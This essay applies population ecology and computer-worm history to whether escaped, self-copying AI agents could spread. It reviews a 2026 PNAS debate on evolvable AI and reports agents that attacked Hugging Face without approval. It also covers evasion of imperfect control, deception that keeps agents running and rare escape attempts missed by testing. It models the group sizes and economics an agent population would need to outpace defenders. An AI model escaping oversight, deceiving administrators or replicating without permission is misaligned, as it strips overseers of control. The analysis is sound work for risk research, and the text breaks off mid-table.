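A population that grows at a constant rate can appear to go through a delay before it spreads. If a population of 20 grows by 20% a year, it has about 120 members after ten years, 770 after twenty and 4,700 after thirty. If nobody notices the species until there are 1,000, it will seem to have stayed rare for two decades and then spread suddenly.

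Other delays have a real cause. Domestic rabbits had spread only locally in Australia for 71 years before wild rabbits from Britain started the invasion of the continent in 1859. Until then, anyone who judged the species by the domestic rabbits would have underestimated its ability to spread. The red fox's slow start in Victoria may not have been a delay. Colonists released foxes several times, so the early releases may have failed before a later one succeeded.

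**Delayed extinctions.** A population can fill its habitat and still be about to die out. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* describes an experiment with 108 populations of a parasitic wasp that lays its eggs in moth eggs. Each population started with one to 20 mated females and had either two patches of moth eggs (a small habitat) or ten. On average, the populations reached the limit of their habitat within two generations. In the small habitats, populations with few founders were more likely to die out, but only in the third to fifth generations.

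Bad luck while numbers are low should do most of its damage at the start, so it doesn't explain the timing well. Inbreeding takes longer to do harm, so it is a more likely cause, especially in a small habitat that keeps numbers low. A count in the second generation would have shown a full habitat and no sign of trouble.

Outside the laboratory, it can be just as hard to tell a doomed population from a successful one. The starlings released in Oregon in 1889 and 1892 evidently died out, although an account from the time described them as increasing.

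Even an invader that has dominated a region for generations can lose most of its population. Australia's wild rabbits had been spreading for 91 years when scientists released the myxoma virus in 1950. No one could have predicted from the rabbits' earlier success how many would die, because they had never been exposed to the virus.

That collapse was deliberate, but the residents could also cause one by adapting to the newcomer. Suppose a newcomer has a birth rate of 1.1 a year and a death rate that starts at 0.8 and rises by 0.02 each year as local predators learn to eat it. A population of 100 grows to about 740 in ten years and peaks at about 950 in year 15, when deaths catch up with births. By year 30 it is back to 100, and by year 40 only one or two are left. The growth rate gives better warning of the decline than the population size does, since by year 10 it has fallen from 30% a year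 to 10% while the population is still growing.

In a small share of Case's model invasions, the newcomer increased at first but then died out because it had changed the numbers of the other species so much that it could no longer survive among them. This happened more often in communities with more species, so diversity may sometimes cause an invasion to fail even after the newcomer has begun to increase.

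## Would escaped AI behave like an invasive species?

When a species arrives somewhere new, it can adapt to its new home while the resident species adapt to it. In 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a dispute about whether AI might also adapt. One side warns that AI may soon evolve beyond human control. The other replies that people still decide which AI systems to copy, and that any systems that escaped would face capable opponents.

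The dispute began in April with *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who think AI could bring about the next major transition in evolution. A major transition is a change in how evolution works, such as the step from single cells to multicellular organisms. There have been only seven or eight in nearly four billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026). Müller is a biologist who studies how viruses evolve, Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Szathmáry co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*.

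The comparison with invasive species seems to come from the press rather than from their paper. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, puts it in quotation marks, but the article doesn't attribute the words to anyone. Their own comparison is with bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) had already likened self-replicating AI to "viruses or other invasive organisms". Perrigo (2026) made the comparison in TIME, in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

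A population doesn't have to evolve to invade. In the birth-death model, it can multiply if its birth rate *b* exceeds its death rate *d*. Evolution can raise *b* or lower *d* later, so a population that starts out failing might recover.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Natural selection requires things that reproduce and have inherited differences that affect how many copies they leave. Müller and colleagues call AI "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can go through this process. An agent could pass on its weights, instructions, memories or tools. If every copy were identical in all of these, natural selection could not occur.

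Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, the environment determines which systems leave more copies, and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in the ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

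The philosopher Maarten Boudry describes their examples in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he later condensed into a commentary for PNAS. Genetic algorithms, which date from the 1960s, belong to the breeder scenario. A programmer sets a goal, and the computer repeatedly varies the candidate solutions that come closest to it. The Tierra experiment belongs to the ecosystem scenario. Its small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without human oversight. Parasites appeared, and then parasites of those parasites, but all inside a sealed environment.

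The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Because the agents get better at programming, they also get better at improving themselves. Müller and colleagues think such methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests and so still determine which agents have offspring.

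Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich use "domesticated" for roughly what Müller and colleagues call the breeder scenario, and "feral" for the ecosystem scenario. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry explains that control over reproduction determines which term applies. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam unsupervised.

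An agent can therefore escape without being feral. The OpenAI agents reached Hugging Face's networks without human approval, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's own computers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). OpenAI could still have switched off those computers.

### Why imperfect control favours evasion

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues expect attempts to control evolving AI to have the same effect. They think that unless control is "100% efficient", a phrase Boudry quotes from their paper, it selects for systems that can get around it.

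Suppose there are 1,000 escaped agents. Each produces new ones at a rate of 1.1 a month, and defenders remove them at a rate of 1.3 per agent per month. Ten of the agents are harder to detect and pass this trait on to their copies, so defenders remove them at a rate of only 0.9. On average, the population falls for almost a year, to about 200, which would give the defenders good reason to think they were winning. It then starts to rise, and after two years there are about 1,200 agents, nearly all descended from the original ten.

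But imperfect control can still succeed. If the defenders removed even the evasive agents at a rate of 1.2, those agents would die out too, although some would survive each month. Müller and colleagues are right that control favours evasion, but the population survives only if some variant can reproduce faster than defenders remove it and appears before the population dies out. Even then, the variant could die out by chance. In the example, there is about a 13% chance that the lines of all ten evasive agents fail.

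AI might also produce better variants much faster than organisms do. A bacterium has to wait for a useful mutation to become resistant. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian network where Szathmáry works, notes in a statement that evolvable AI could instead inherit what earlier systems had learned and improve itself by design. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming". According to TechRadar, one system that discovered how to escape could immediately teach the others.

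Sharing has a drawback for the agents, however, since a population that relies on one method of escape can fail all at once.

Müller and colleagues want people to keep control of AI reproduction because they expect selection to favour systems that exploit any gap in that control. They say in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that the control must be centralised, "absolute and complete". Their paper proposes restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that deception is no longer an advantage.

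### The case that AI is still domesticated

The argument that evolution could turn AI against people is older than the PNAS paper. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour agents that replace human workers, deceive others and gain power, even if nobody wants this outcome. In TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks gives the example of social media platforms, which keep the algorithms that capture attention and drop those that don't. Platforms that refuse to use addictive methods lose out to those that use them.

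Friederich and Boudry (2025) reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection doesn't always produce selfishness. Their abstract, which Boudry reproduces in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. The more that intelligent agents direct it, the less it resembles natural selection in the wild. Dog breeders, for example, don't let dogs that attack people reproduce. Some breeds are aggressive towards other animals, but only because breeders wanted them to be.

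AI companies, their customers and regulators mostly want obedient and helpful systems, so Boudry expects selection to favour those traits. Because companies also retrain models that behave deceptively, deception usually makes a model less likely to survive in its current form.

Australia's rabbits lend this some support, since wild rabbits, not domestic ones, overran the continent. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay makes a similar point about feral dogs, which keep many traits that people bred into their ancestors. AI has no wild ancestors, so the first feral AIs would descend from systems that people had selected for docility.

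But besides docility, companies select for abilities that would help an escaped agent, such as writing software, finding its way around unfamiliar computers and finishing long tasks without help. Developers also train each new generation of agents to need less supervision, whereas domestic rabbits may have lost some of what they need to live in the wild.

### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues object that Friederich and Boudry assume central control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, making it "open-weight", anyone can copy and modify it. Users, hobbyists and competitors then influence which versions spread. To Müller and colleagues, this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

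Boudry replies that domestication has usually happened without a central programme. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, and their animals and crops were still domesticated. Different people also want different things, so having many breeders should make it less likely that all AI becomes selfish in the same way.

That answers the claim that decentralisation is already the same as natural selection. But decentralisation could still be dangerous, because a feral population could start with a single system. If 10,000 people each modify a model and one of them makes their version copy itself without permission, the good behaviour of the other 9,999 doesn't stop it. Each further version adds to the colonization pressure.

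Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after a model leaves its developer. A company may train a model to be docile, but a platform may favour versions that keep users engaged, and criminals may favour versions that evade filters or attack other computers. Boudry accepts that such selection can do harm, and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. But he does not count it as blind evolution, because people choose the traits for their own purposes.

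The distinction matters more for deciding who is responsible than for predicting what happens after an escape. Software that a criminal has bred to avoid detection will be just as hard to detect once the criminal loses control of it.

### Intelligence, deception and testing

Farmers kept control of their animals partly because they bred them for traits such as milk yield or fur colour, which had little effect on how easy the animals were to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues warn that this closes "the very gap that enables human control". Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection, not from intelligence alone.

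Chess is an unusually safe skill, though, because winning more games doesn't give a program access to more computers. An agent that gets better at breaking into computers might gain that access, which would raise *b* in the birth-death model whether or not the agent wanted anything. Boudry makes much the same point in *What Does AI Want?* about viruses, which can do great damage without wanting to. A lack of selfish desires may make agents less likely to try to escape, but it wouldn't stop a self-copying agent from spreading once it had escaped.

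The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say AI systems already deceive, and that hidden triggers for bad behaviour survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry thinks most apparent deception is closer to storytelling, because models learn from human-written text and a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will tend to write what a rogue AI would do. Deception would evolve only if deceptive systems left more copies than honest ones over many generations.

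*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that it makes little difference whether deception evolved or emerged from training. Either way, it gives a system leverage over people, which could help it gain further abilities, including replication. Boudry still doesn't call this deception in the biological sense, because the model's own future doesn't depend on whether the trick works, but he accepts that imitated deception can be worrying.

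The reply is stronger on this point. An administrator who believes a false message may leave an agent running, whatever caused the agent to write it. If that agent can copy itself, its deception starts to affect how many copies survive, which is the feedback Boudry says is missing.

Müller and colleagues also argue in their reply that behavioural tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Developers have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, or "phenotype", because the systems are so hard to understand from the inside. Suppose an agent tries to escape once in every 100,000 tasks. If its developer tests it on 10,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance of seeing no attempt. If customers then give it ten million tasks, it will try to escape about 100 times on average.

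Boudry agrees there is some risk, but notes that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genetics. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a developer who misjudges a model, unlike a breeder who misjudges a dog, may already have thousands of copies running.

### What would happen if AI went feral

Boudry is more pessimistic about escape than the title of his PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, might suggest. In the longer essay, he thinks it plausible that self-replicating AI will eventually get into the wild, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. He also agrees with Müller and colleagues that it would probably be very hard to eradicate, because each attempt would favour the systems best at surviving it.

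Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Virus writers and defenders have competed for decades without either side winning permanently. Cybersecurity experts would have domesticated AI to help them, and he thinks they would need it to track down feral AI. He believes feral AI would threaten humanity's existence only if it improved itself so fast that nobody had time to respond.

Boudry supports this with examples from biology, where parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. But these examples mostly involve species that have lived together for a long time. Newcomers can be far deadlier, as the chytrid fungus is to amphibians and the grey squirrel's virus is to red squirrels. Boudry himself mentions one exception, the large mammals that humans helped to drive extinct in the late Pleistocene. He argues that feral AI would differ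 from those humans because it would have to compete with intelligent, domesticated AI.

Whether that helps the defenders depends partly on how secure the domesticated systems are. An AI agent that monitors a network can remove intruders, but an intruder that hijacks the agent adds it to the feral population. Domesticated agents could therefore raise the feral population's death rate, its birth rate, or both.

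The sides also argued over a comparison with COVID-19. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was instead that scientists knew all the conceivable routes by which new animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed them all in advance, and thinks it will be just as hard to predict which kinds of feral AI would cause trouble.

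If he is right that people can't foresee the dangerous kinds of AI, that would weaken his case as well as theirs. Regulators couldn't block every route to those kinds of AI, and defenders couldn't prepare for them in advance.

### Precaution and the ban both sides support

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Müller and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since that range includes the collapse of human society. They cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

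Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear energy led countries to burn more fossil fuel, and the resulting air pollution killed tens of thousands of people. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused more clots than the vaccine did. He is more sympathetic to a narrower rule that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

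Both sides still agree that feral AI would be dangerous. *The Selfish Machine* says that superintelligent AI reproducing without human supervision could pose "a grave danger to human societies", and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Objections to the precautionary principle are weak against such a ban, because few useful products need to copy themselves onto other people's computers.

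Complete central control of AI reproduction is a much larger demand. Taken literally, it would stop people from freely copying and modifying open-weight models, which many do for harmless reasons. Someone could therefore support the ban but reject the rest of Müller and colleagues' proposal.

### Turning the dispute into measurements

A regulator who accepted the distinction between breeders and ecosystems would still need to know which of the two a particular system belonged to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a second letter to PNAS, propose checking five properties:

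- whether the system can replicate or create new instances by itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or other features persist from one version to the next;
- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning itself;
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, the market or the need to evade detection;
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers or other parts of the outside world.

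Boudry could probably agree with Müller and colleagues on how to score the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its agents vary and pass on their code, and benchmarks select among them, but the agents don't reproduce on their own outside the experiment. Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's lineage, make its variants revocable, and prevent agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

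The checklist can identify a system that might evolve, but not how likely that system's population is to grow. Ecological models might help with that. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, *npj Complexity*, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems. It presents them as illustrations of a method for informing AI governance, and discusses the method's limitations.

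The ratio *b*/*d* from the birth-death model could serve as an indicator of this kind, but its usefulness depends on the model's assumptions. A single value of *b*/*d* would be misleading if agents did better in large groups than in small ones.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model that possibility. They count an AI system as a member of the population only if it can help add more members. When agents work alone, each attempt to add more succeeds with probability *q*, and each success adds *κ* agents on average. In the time an attempt takes, the population loses a fraction *μ* of its existing agents. It grows if *κq* is greater than *μ*, whatever its size.

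When all *N* agents work together on one attempt, the chance of success *p*(*N*) can rise with the size of the group. The expected change in the population over one attempt is then

***N* × [*κp*(*N*) − *μ*]**

This can produce an Allee effect, in which a small group of agents fails too often to replace its losses, but a large group of the same agents succeeds often enough to grow.

To estimate *p*(*N*), Crawley and Tanaka treat the task as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They also assume that each increase in depth solves a constant share of the cases that had failed so far. Extra agents therefore help, but with diminishing returns. If their combined work grows as a power of their number, the result has the form

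***p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × *N*^(−*s*)**

where *p*₁ is the chance that one agent succeeds alone and *s* measures how much collaboration helps. Suppose each success adds two agents per existing member (*κ* = 2) and 40% of agents are lost during each attempt (*μ* = 0.4). The group then needs a success rate above 20% to grow. The table gives the size it would have to reach.

| Success rate of one agent | Critical size, weak collaboration (*s* = 0.02) | Critical size, stronger collaboration (*s* = 0.05) |
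|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,400 | 31 |
| 10% | 360 | 11 |
| 15% | 21 | 3 |

With weak collaboration, raising one agent's success rate from 10% to 15% cuts the critical population size from 360 to 21. A test of 20 agents could therefore show a declining population but be little help in predicting what 1,000 would do. Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments and re-estimating the critical size for each new generation of models.

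They describe the model as a toy, and several of its assumptions favour large populations. It assumes computers and stolen passwords don't run short, and a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. If defenders notice 1,000 agents faster than ten, losses could rise with group size and cancel the benefit of working together.

The equation also tracks the average outcome, which can be far from the typical one when all the agents share one attempt. With 1,000 agents, a 10% success rate for one agent and weak collaboration, the group succeeds about 22% of the time. A success multiplies the population by 2.6, while a failure leaves 60% of it. One success and four failures therefore leave about a third of the original population (2.6 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.34). Most such populations would shrink, but a few would grow enough to raise the average. Agents could avoid some of this risk by making many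 separate attempts in smaller teams, but each team would lose some of the benefit of collaboration.

### Three questions of fact

Much of the disagreement depends on facts about software and the people who defend against it. Boudry expects an arms race, which assumes that defenders can keep pace with self-copying software, and his main evidence is the record of computer viruses and worms. Müller and colleagues could reply that those programs couldn't redesign themselves as a capable agent might. The record can still show how far self-copying software spreads before defenders respond, and whether they usually eliminate it or only reduce it.

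It is also unclear whether agents can copy themselves faster than they are lost. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers, as evidence that the threat is close. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution. Successful copying shows that *b* can be above zero, but an experiment in which nobody tries to shut down the copies doesn't measure *d*.

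Finally, escaped agents might meet fewer enemies or more. An agent that copies its weights to another computer escapes its developer's power to switch it off, but not network administrators and cloud providers. It may also run into security software that its developer never used in testing. Some of these defenders would be new to such agents, and might be unfamiliar to the agent too.

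## What computer viruses and worms show

Boudry expects feral AI to lead to an arms race because decades of computer viruses and worms have produced one. *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (Spafford, 2003) defines a virus as code that adds itself to other programs and runs only when they do, and a worm as a program that runs by itself and copies itself to other machines. There is clear evidence that most self-copying software fails, but much weaker evidence that defenders are the reason.

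### How many viruses ever spread

In the early 1990s, researchers at IBM recorded virus incidents in a fixed population of PCs at large, well-protected companies. They counted one incident each time a virus got in from outside, however many PCs it infected. Kephart and White (1992) report in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* that only 15% to 20% of the more than 700 viruses in IBM's collection had ever appeared in these companies, most of them just once or twice. Ten viruses caused 69% of the incidents in 1991. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) report in *Computer Viruses* that by 1995 the collection had grown to thousands, and fewer than 10% had appeared in an incident.

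Even the successful viruses were rare. In the last quarter of 1991, about 0.1% of the PCs caught a virus from outside.

Both shares are close to what the tens rule predicts for a single step, but this means little. A virus that turns up once has escaped, but it hasn't necessarily established itself, so the establishment rate must have been lower. The rate also depends on who is counting:

- **Authors** could count every virus they wrote, including those that never left their own computers. Nobody has such a list.
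- **Collectors** count the viruses they obtain, often from other collectors. IBM generally treated two viruses as different if at least several bytes of code didn't match, so slightly edited copies could add to the total.
- **Defenders** count what reaches the machines they protect. A virus that was common in universities could be missing from IBM's companies.

Counting incidents and counting infected machines also give very different results. The research firm Dataquest surveyed organisations responsible for about 600,000 PCs and reported the share of organisations that had found a virus. The *New York Times* presented one such figure, 63%, as the share of PC users. Kephart and White estimate that mistakes like this made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was. A count of deviant AI agents could likewise fail to show whether they came from one escape or many.

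Early growth rates were also a poor guide to later spread. Incidents in the first three quarters of 1990 fitted a doubling time of 4.7 months. At that rate they would have increased ninefold by the end of 1991, but they increased only 2.5-fold.

### What kept viruses rare

Defenders inside the companies did contain viruses. The average incident involved 3.4 PCs when the companies were first introducing antivirus software, training and central reporting, and 1.6 PCs in 1991. If each infected PC infects an average of *R* others, and *R* is below one, an outbreak that starts on one PC reaches 1/(1 − *R*) PCs on average. The two averages correspond to an *R* of about 0.7 and 0.4. The true values were somewhat higher, because the averages include infected diskettes that staff caught before any PC was infected. With *R* below one, the viruses in these companies were a sink population.

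White and colleagues, who developed antivirus software themselves, concluded that it did not explain the major worldwide changes in how common different viruses were. Even old antivirus programs could detect all the common viruses, so wider use should have reduced them all, but some declined while others spread.

Changes in computers explained the pattern better. Three viruses lost their habitat and could not adapt to a new one. The Brain virus spread among PCs that started from a diskette, and it nearly disappeared once most PCs started from a hard disk. Stoned declined as manufacturers switched to smaller diskettes. Jerusalem was one of the most common viruses in 1990, but IBM saw only one incident in the first part of 1995. It often stopped Windows from starting, so owners had to remove it even if they didn't know what was wrong.

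### The epidemic threshold

The IBM researchers used a birth-death model much like the one for founders, with infections as births and removals as deaths. A virus dies out if removals outpace infections. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (Kephart and White, 1993) gives this as one reason that so few known viruses appeared in real incidents.

On a network, the birth rate also depends on how many links each machine has. Let *λ* be the rate at which an infection passes along one link, divided by the rate at which infected machines are cleaned. If every machine has about the same number of links, ⟨*k*⟩, an infected machine in a healthy network infects about *λ*⟨*k*⟩ others before it is cleaned. The infection persists only if this is greater than one, so the threshold is

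***λ*c = 1/⟨*k*⟩**

With six links per machine, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.167. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated such a network in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* and found a threshold of 0.164. At *λ* = 0.1, each infected machine infects 0.6 others and the virus disappears. At *λ* = 0.2, it infects 1.2 others, and the virus levels off at about 17% of machines.

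Real networks are much less even, because a few machines, such as mail servers, have very many links. These hubs catch infections more easily and also pass them on to more machines, so a hub's influence grows with the square of its number of links. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, showed that this can remove the threshold altogether. The general formula, which they derive in *Immunization of complex networks*, is

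***λ*c = ⟨*k*⟩/⟨*k*²⟩**

where ⟨*k*²⟩ is the average of the squared number of links.

If 990 machines have five links each and ten hubs have 105 each, the average is still six, but the average square rises from 36 to 135. The threshold falls to 6/135, or about 0.044, so a virus with *λ* = 0.1 would now persist. As the largest hubs gain more links, the threshold approaches zero.

The epidemic threshold never quite reaches zero in a real network, because the number of machines is finite. But *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) reports that assuming every machine has about the same number of links can overestimate the threshold tenfold or more.

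The formula can also overestimate the threshold when the links are fixed and machines can be reinfected. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, found that a single hub with *k* links can then sustain an infection if *λ* exceeds 1/√*k*, because its neighbours keep reinfecting it. For a hub with 10,000 links, this threshold is only 0.01. If each machine becomes immune after its first infection, the hub can't sustain the infection this way. It is therefore better to patch a machine, which closes the flaw that let the infection in, than just to clean it.

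A virus can stay rare even when the threshold is low. In the 2001 model with an average of six links, a virus with *λ* = 0.05 persists in only about 0.25% of machines. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani use this to explain why real viruses lasted so long at such low levels. The IBM researchers instead attributed the viruses' slow growth to people exchanging software mostly within small groups.

Most viruses disappeared quickly. Among 814 that antivirus researchers recorded between 1996 and 2000, the share still circulating dropped sharply in the first two months. The survivors typically lasted about 14 months, or six to nine months if they infected program files. These lifetimes are probably underestimates, because the analysis included only viruses that both appeared and vanished in those four years. Antivirus software that could remove a new virus was usually available within days or weeks,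 so viruses lasted this long mainly because people were slow to protect their machines.

Defenders can also take advantage of hubs. In the uneven example at *λ* = 0.2, they would have to protect about 78% of the machines to end the outbreak if they chose machines at random. Protecting just the ten hubs would end it too, by raising the threshold to about 0.24, above *λ*. For AI agents, the hubs might be large cloud providers, which many agents would depend on for computers.

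### Three worms that spread fast

Most viruses needed months or years to become widespread, but a few worms took less than a day.

| Outbreak | Machines infected | Time | What ended the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, November 1988 | 3,000 to 6,000 | About a day | Instructions and patches from programmers |
| Code Red, July 2001 | Over 359,000 | Under 14 hours | A stop date in its own code |
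| Code Red, August 2001 | About 275,000 | First day | Few targets left, then patches |
| Slammer, January 2003 | At least 75,000 | Mostly within 10 minutes | Few targets left |

The Morris worm infected 5% to 10% of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet. People noticed the worm because it infected the same machines repeatedly until some could no longer work, and this clumsy design considerably helped the successful effort to stop it. Within 12 hours of its discovery, programmers at Berkeley had found temporary measures to stop it, and by the next evening they had posted patches for the flaws it used. Spafford notes that the advice travelled slowly because some sites had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves.

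The first version of the Code Red worm spread poorly. Every copy tried the same list of addresses, so new copies mostly reached machines that were already infected or couldn't be infected. A week later, a nearly identical version appeared in which each copy used a different list. CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms* calls this a "seemingly minor change", but the new version infected more than 359,000 machines on the day it appeared.

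Microsoft had published a patch more than three weeks before the Code-Red worm broke out, but the outbreak continued until midnight, when the worm was programmed to stop spreading and attack a White House website. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) reports daily tests of a random sample of the infected machines after the outbreak. Despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August, the share of machines that were patched rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day in late July. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm had returned.

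Their data also show that counting addresses can easily overstate the number of infected machines. In the first half of August, they saw two million internet addresses spreading the worm, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes. Many machines had changed address and been counted repeatedly. An AI agent that moves between accounts could also be counted repeatedly.

The number of machines infected by Slammer initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many network operators began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but was too late to prevent infections. A patch had already been available for six months. According to IT World Canada, cleanup was easy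 because administrators only had to restart the server and then patch it or block the worm's route in.

Defenders stopped the Morris worm, but only after it had reached thousands of machines. They did not stop Slammer or the first large outbreak of Code Red, even though patches were already available. They were much better at keeping these worms from lasting than at stopping their initial spread.

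### Why identical software helps a worm

Diversity can help an ecological community resist a newcomer, but a network of identical machines has none, so a worm that can get past one machine's defences can get past every machine's.

A worm spreads less easily when computers run different programs. Suppose an infected machine reaches 20 others before somebody cleans it. If they all run the same flawed program, it infects them all. If machines are divided evenly among ten programs and the worm can attack only one, it infects two on average. With 40 programs the average is 0.5, and the worm dies out because each infected machine infects fewer than one other. The Morris worm could run on only two families of computer, which is one reason at least 90% of the internet escaped it.

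The comparison with biotic resistance is loose, because machines running other software don't compete with the worm or attack it. They are closer to unsuitable habitat. Variety in software gives less protection against fast worms, which can make many failed attempts in a short time. Before Slammer, security researchers thought that programs on fewer than about 20,000 machines were fairly safe, since a worm would rarely find a machine running one. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect every machine running such a program in under an hour.

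Uniform software has one advantage for defenders, since the same patch works everywhere. This uniformity helps them more than it helps the worm only if they install the patch before the worm spreads.

### A worm in 2025

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public registry where programmers download packages of JavaScript code. It stole developers' login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages, which other developers then installed. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

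The registry was a hub, as in the network model. It let the worm reach many developers, but it also let one company cut off the worm's main route. The intervention stopped that outbreak, but a new version of the worm spread through npm in November.

### How far the precedent applies to AI agents

Large worm outbreaks became less common after the 2000s. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, attributes this partly to defenders, who patched faster, detected attacks sooner and made software harder to break into. The internet also became less uniform. Attackers also had less reason to release worms, because unknown security flaws had become valuable for spying and crime, and a conspicuous worm would expose the flaw it used. The decline therefore partly reflects attackers' goals, which an AI agent might not share.

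Strong evidence still supports Boudry's side of the argument. Malware has had decades to spread across billions of machines, and it has not taken over the internet. Within well-run organisations, ordinary precautions were enough to ensure that each infection caused fewer than one new infection on average.

An agent that carries its own model would also be far less mobile than a worm. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, so a 100-megabit connection could in theory send more than 30,000 copies of it every second. Sending a 100-gigabyte file of weights over the same connection would take over two hours. Most computers that a worm could infect would be too weak to run a large model. An agent could avoid both problems by using a model on somebody else's servers, but then the owner of those servers could cut it off.

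However, much of the malware failed for reasons that might not apply to a capable agent. Viruses and worms could not plan, earn money or redesign themselves. The copies of Code Red's first version all tried the same addresses, and a person had to correct the mistake. An agent that can write software might notice such a mistake and fix it itself. Brain and Stoned disappeared because people stopped using the equipment they were written for, but an agent could rewrite its code for the new equipment. An agent that could find different flaws in different programs would also remove much of the protection that variety gives. In the example with 40 programs, it would need to be able to attack only three to infect 1.5 machines on average and start spreading.

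Rohlf argued in 2024 that no existing model could break into other systems well enough to do this. That argument is out of date now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. His point that AI can also find and repair flaws for defenders has held up better. But the Code Red survey suggests that finding flaws may not be enough, since a third of the infected machines were still unpatched weeks after the outbreak had made the danger obvious.

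The precedent is therefore good evidence about software that relies on one fixed method, and weak evidence about software that can replace its method when it fails. A large, fast outbreak would not by itself show that AI agents had broken the pattern, because Slammer was large and fast too. More telling evidence would be:

- **Replacement under attack.** Each agent leaves more than one successor, over several generations, while defenders are actively removing them and no new agents escape.
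- **Recovery after a fix.** Defenders close the route that the agents were using, the population falls from 10,000 to 500, and the survivors find another route and return to 10,000 without human help.
- **Spread across different systems.** Descendants of one agent establish themselves on several kinds of software, or with several cloud providers, that have no flaw in common.
- **Survival without the original habitat.** The agents keep running after their first provider has closed every account, because they have found or paid for other computers.

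## Can a population of AI agents replace its losses?

The Slammer worm copied itself for free, but an AI agent that carries its own model needs a powerful computer, which it has to rent or steal. Suppose a copy survives for *L* days on average, nets *s* dollars a day after paying its running costs, and needs *C* dollars to set up a new copy. If it spends everything it nets on new copies, the number of successors it leaves is

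***R* = *sL*/*C***

*R* is the ratio *b*/*d* from the birth-death model, where *b* is *s*/*C* copies a day and *d* is 1/*L*. The population can grow only if *R* is above one.

With the invented figures *s* = 4 and *C* = 50, a copy that lasts 5 days earns $20 and leaves 0.4 successors, so the population dies out. A copy that lasts 30 days earns $120 and leaves 2.4 successors, so the population at first doubles about every 15 days. A copy must last 12.5 days to replace itself.

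Each kind of defence changes a different term:

| Defence | Effect |
|---|---|
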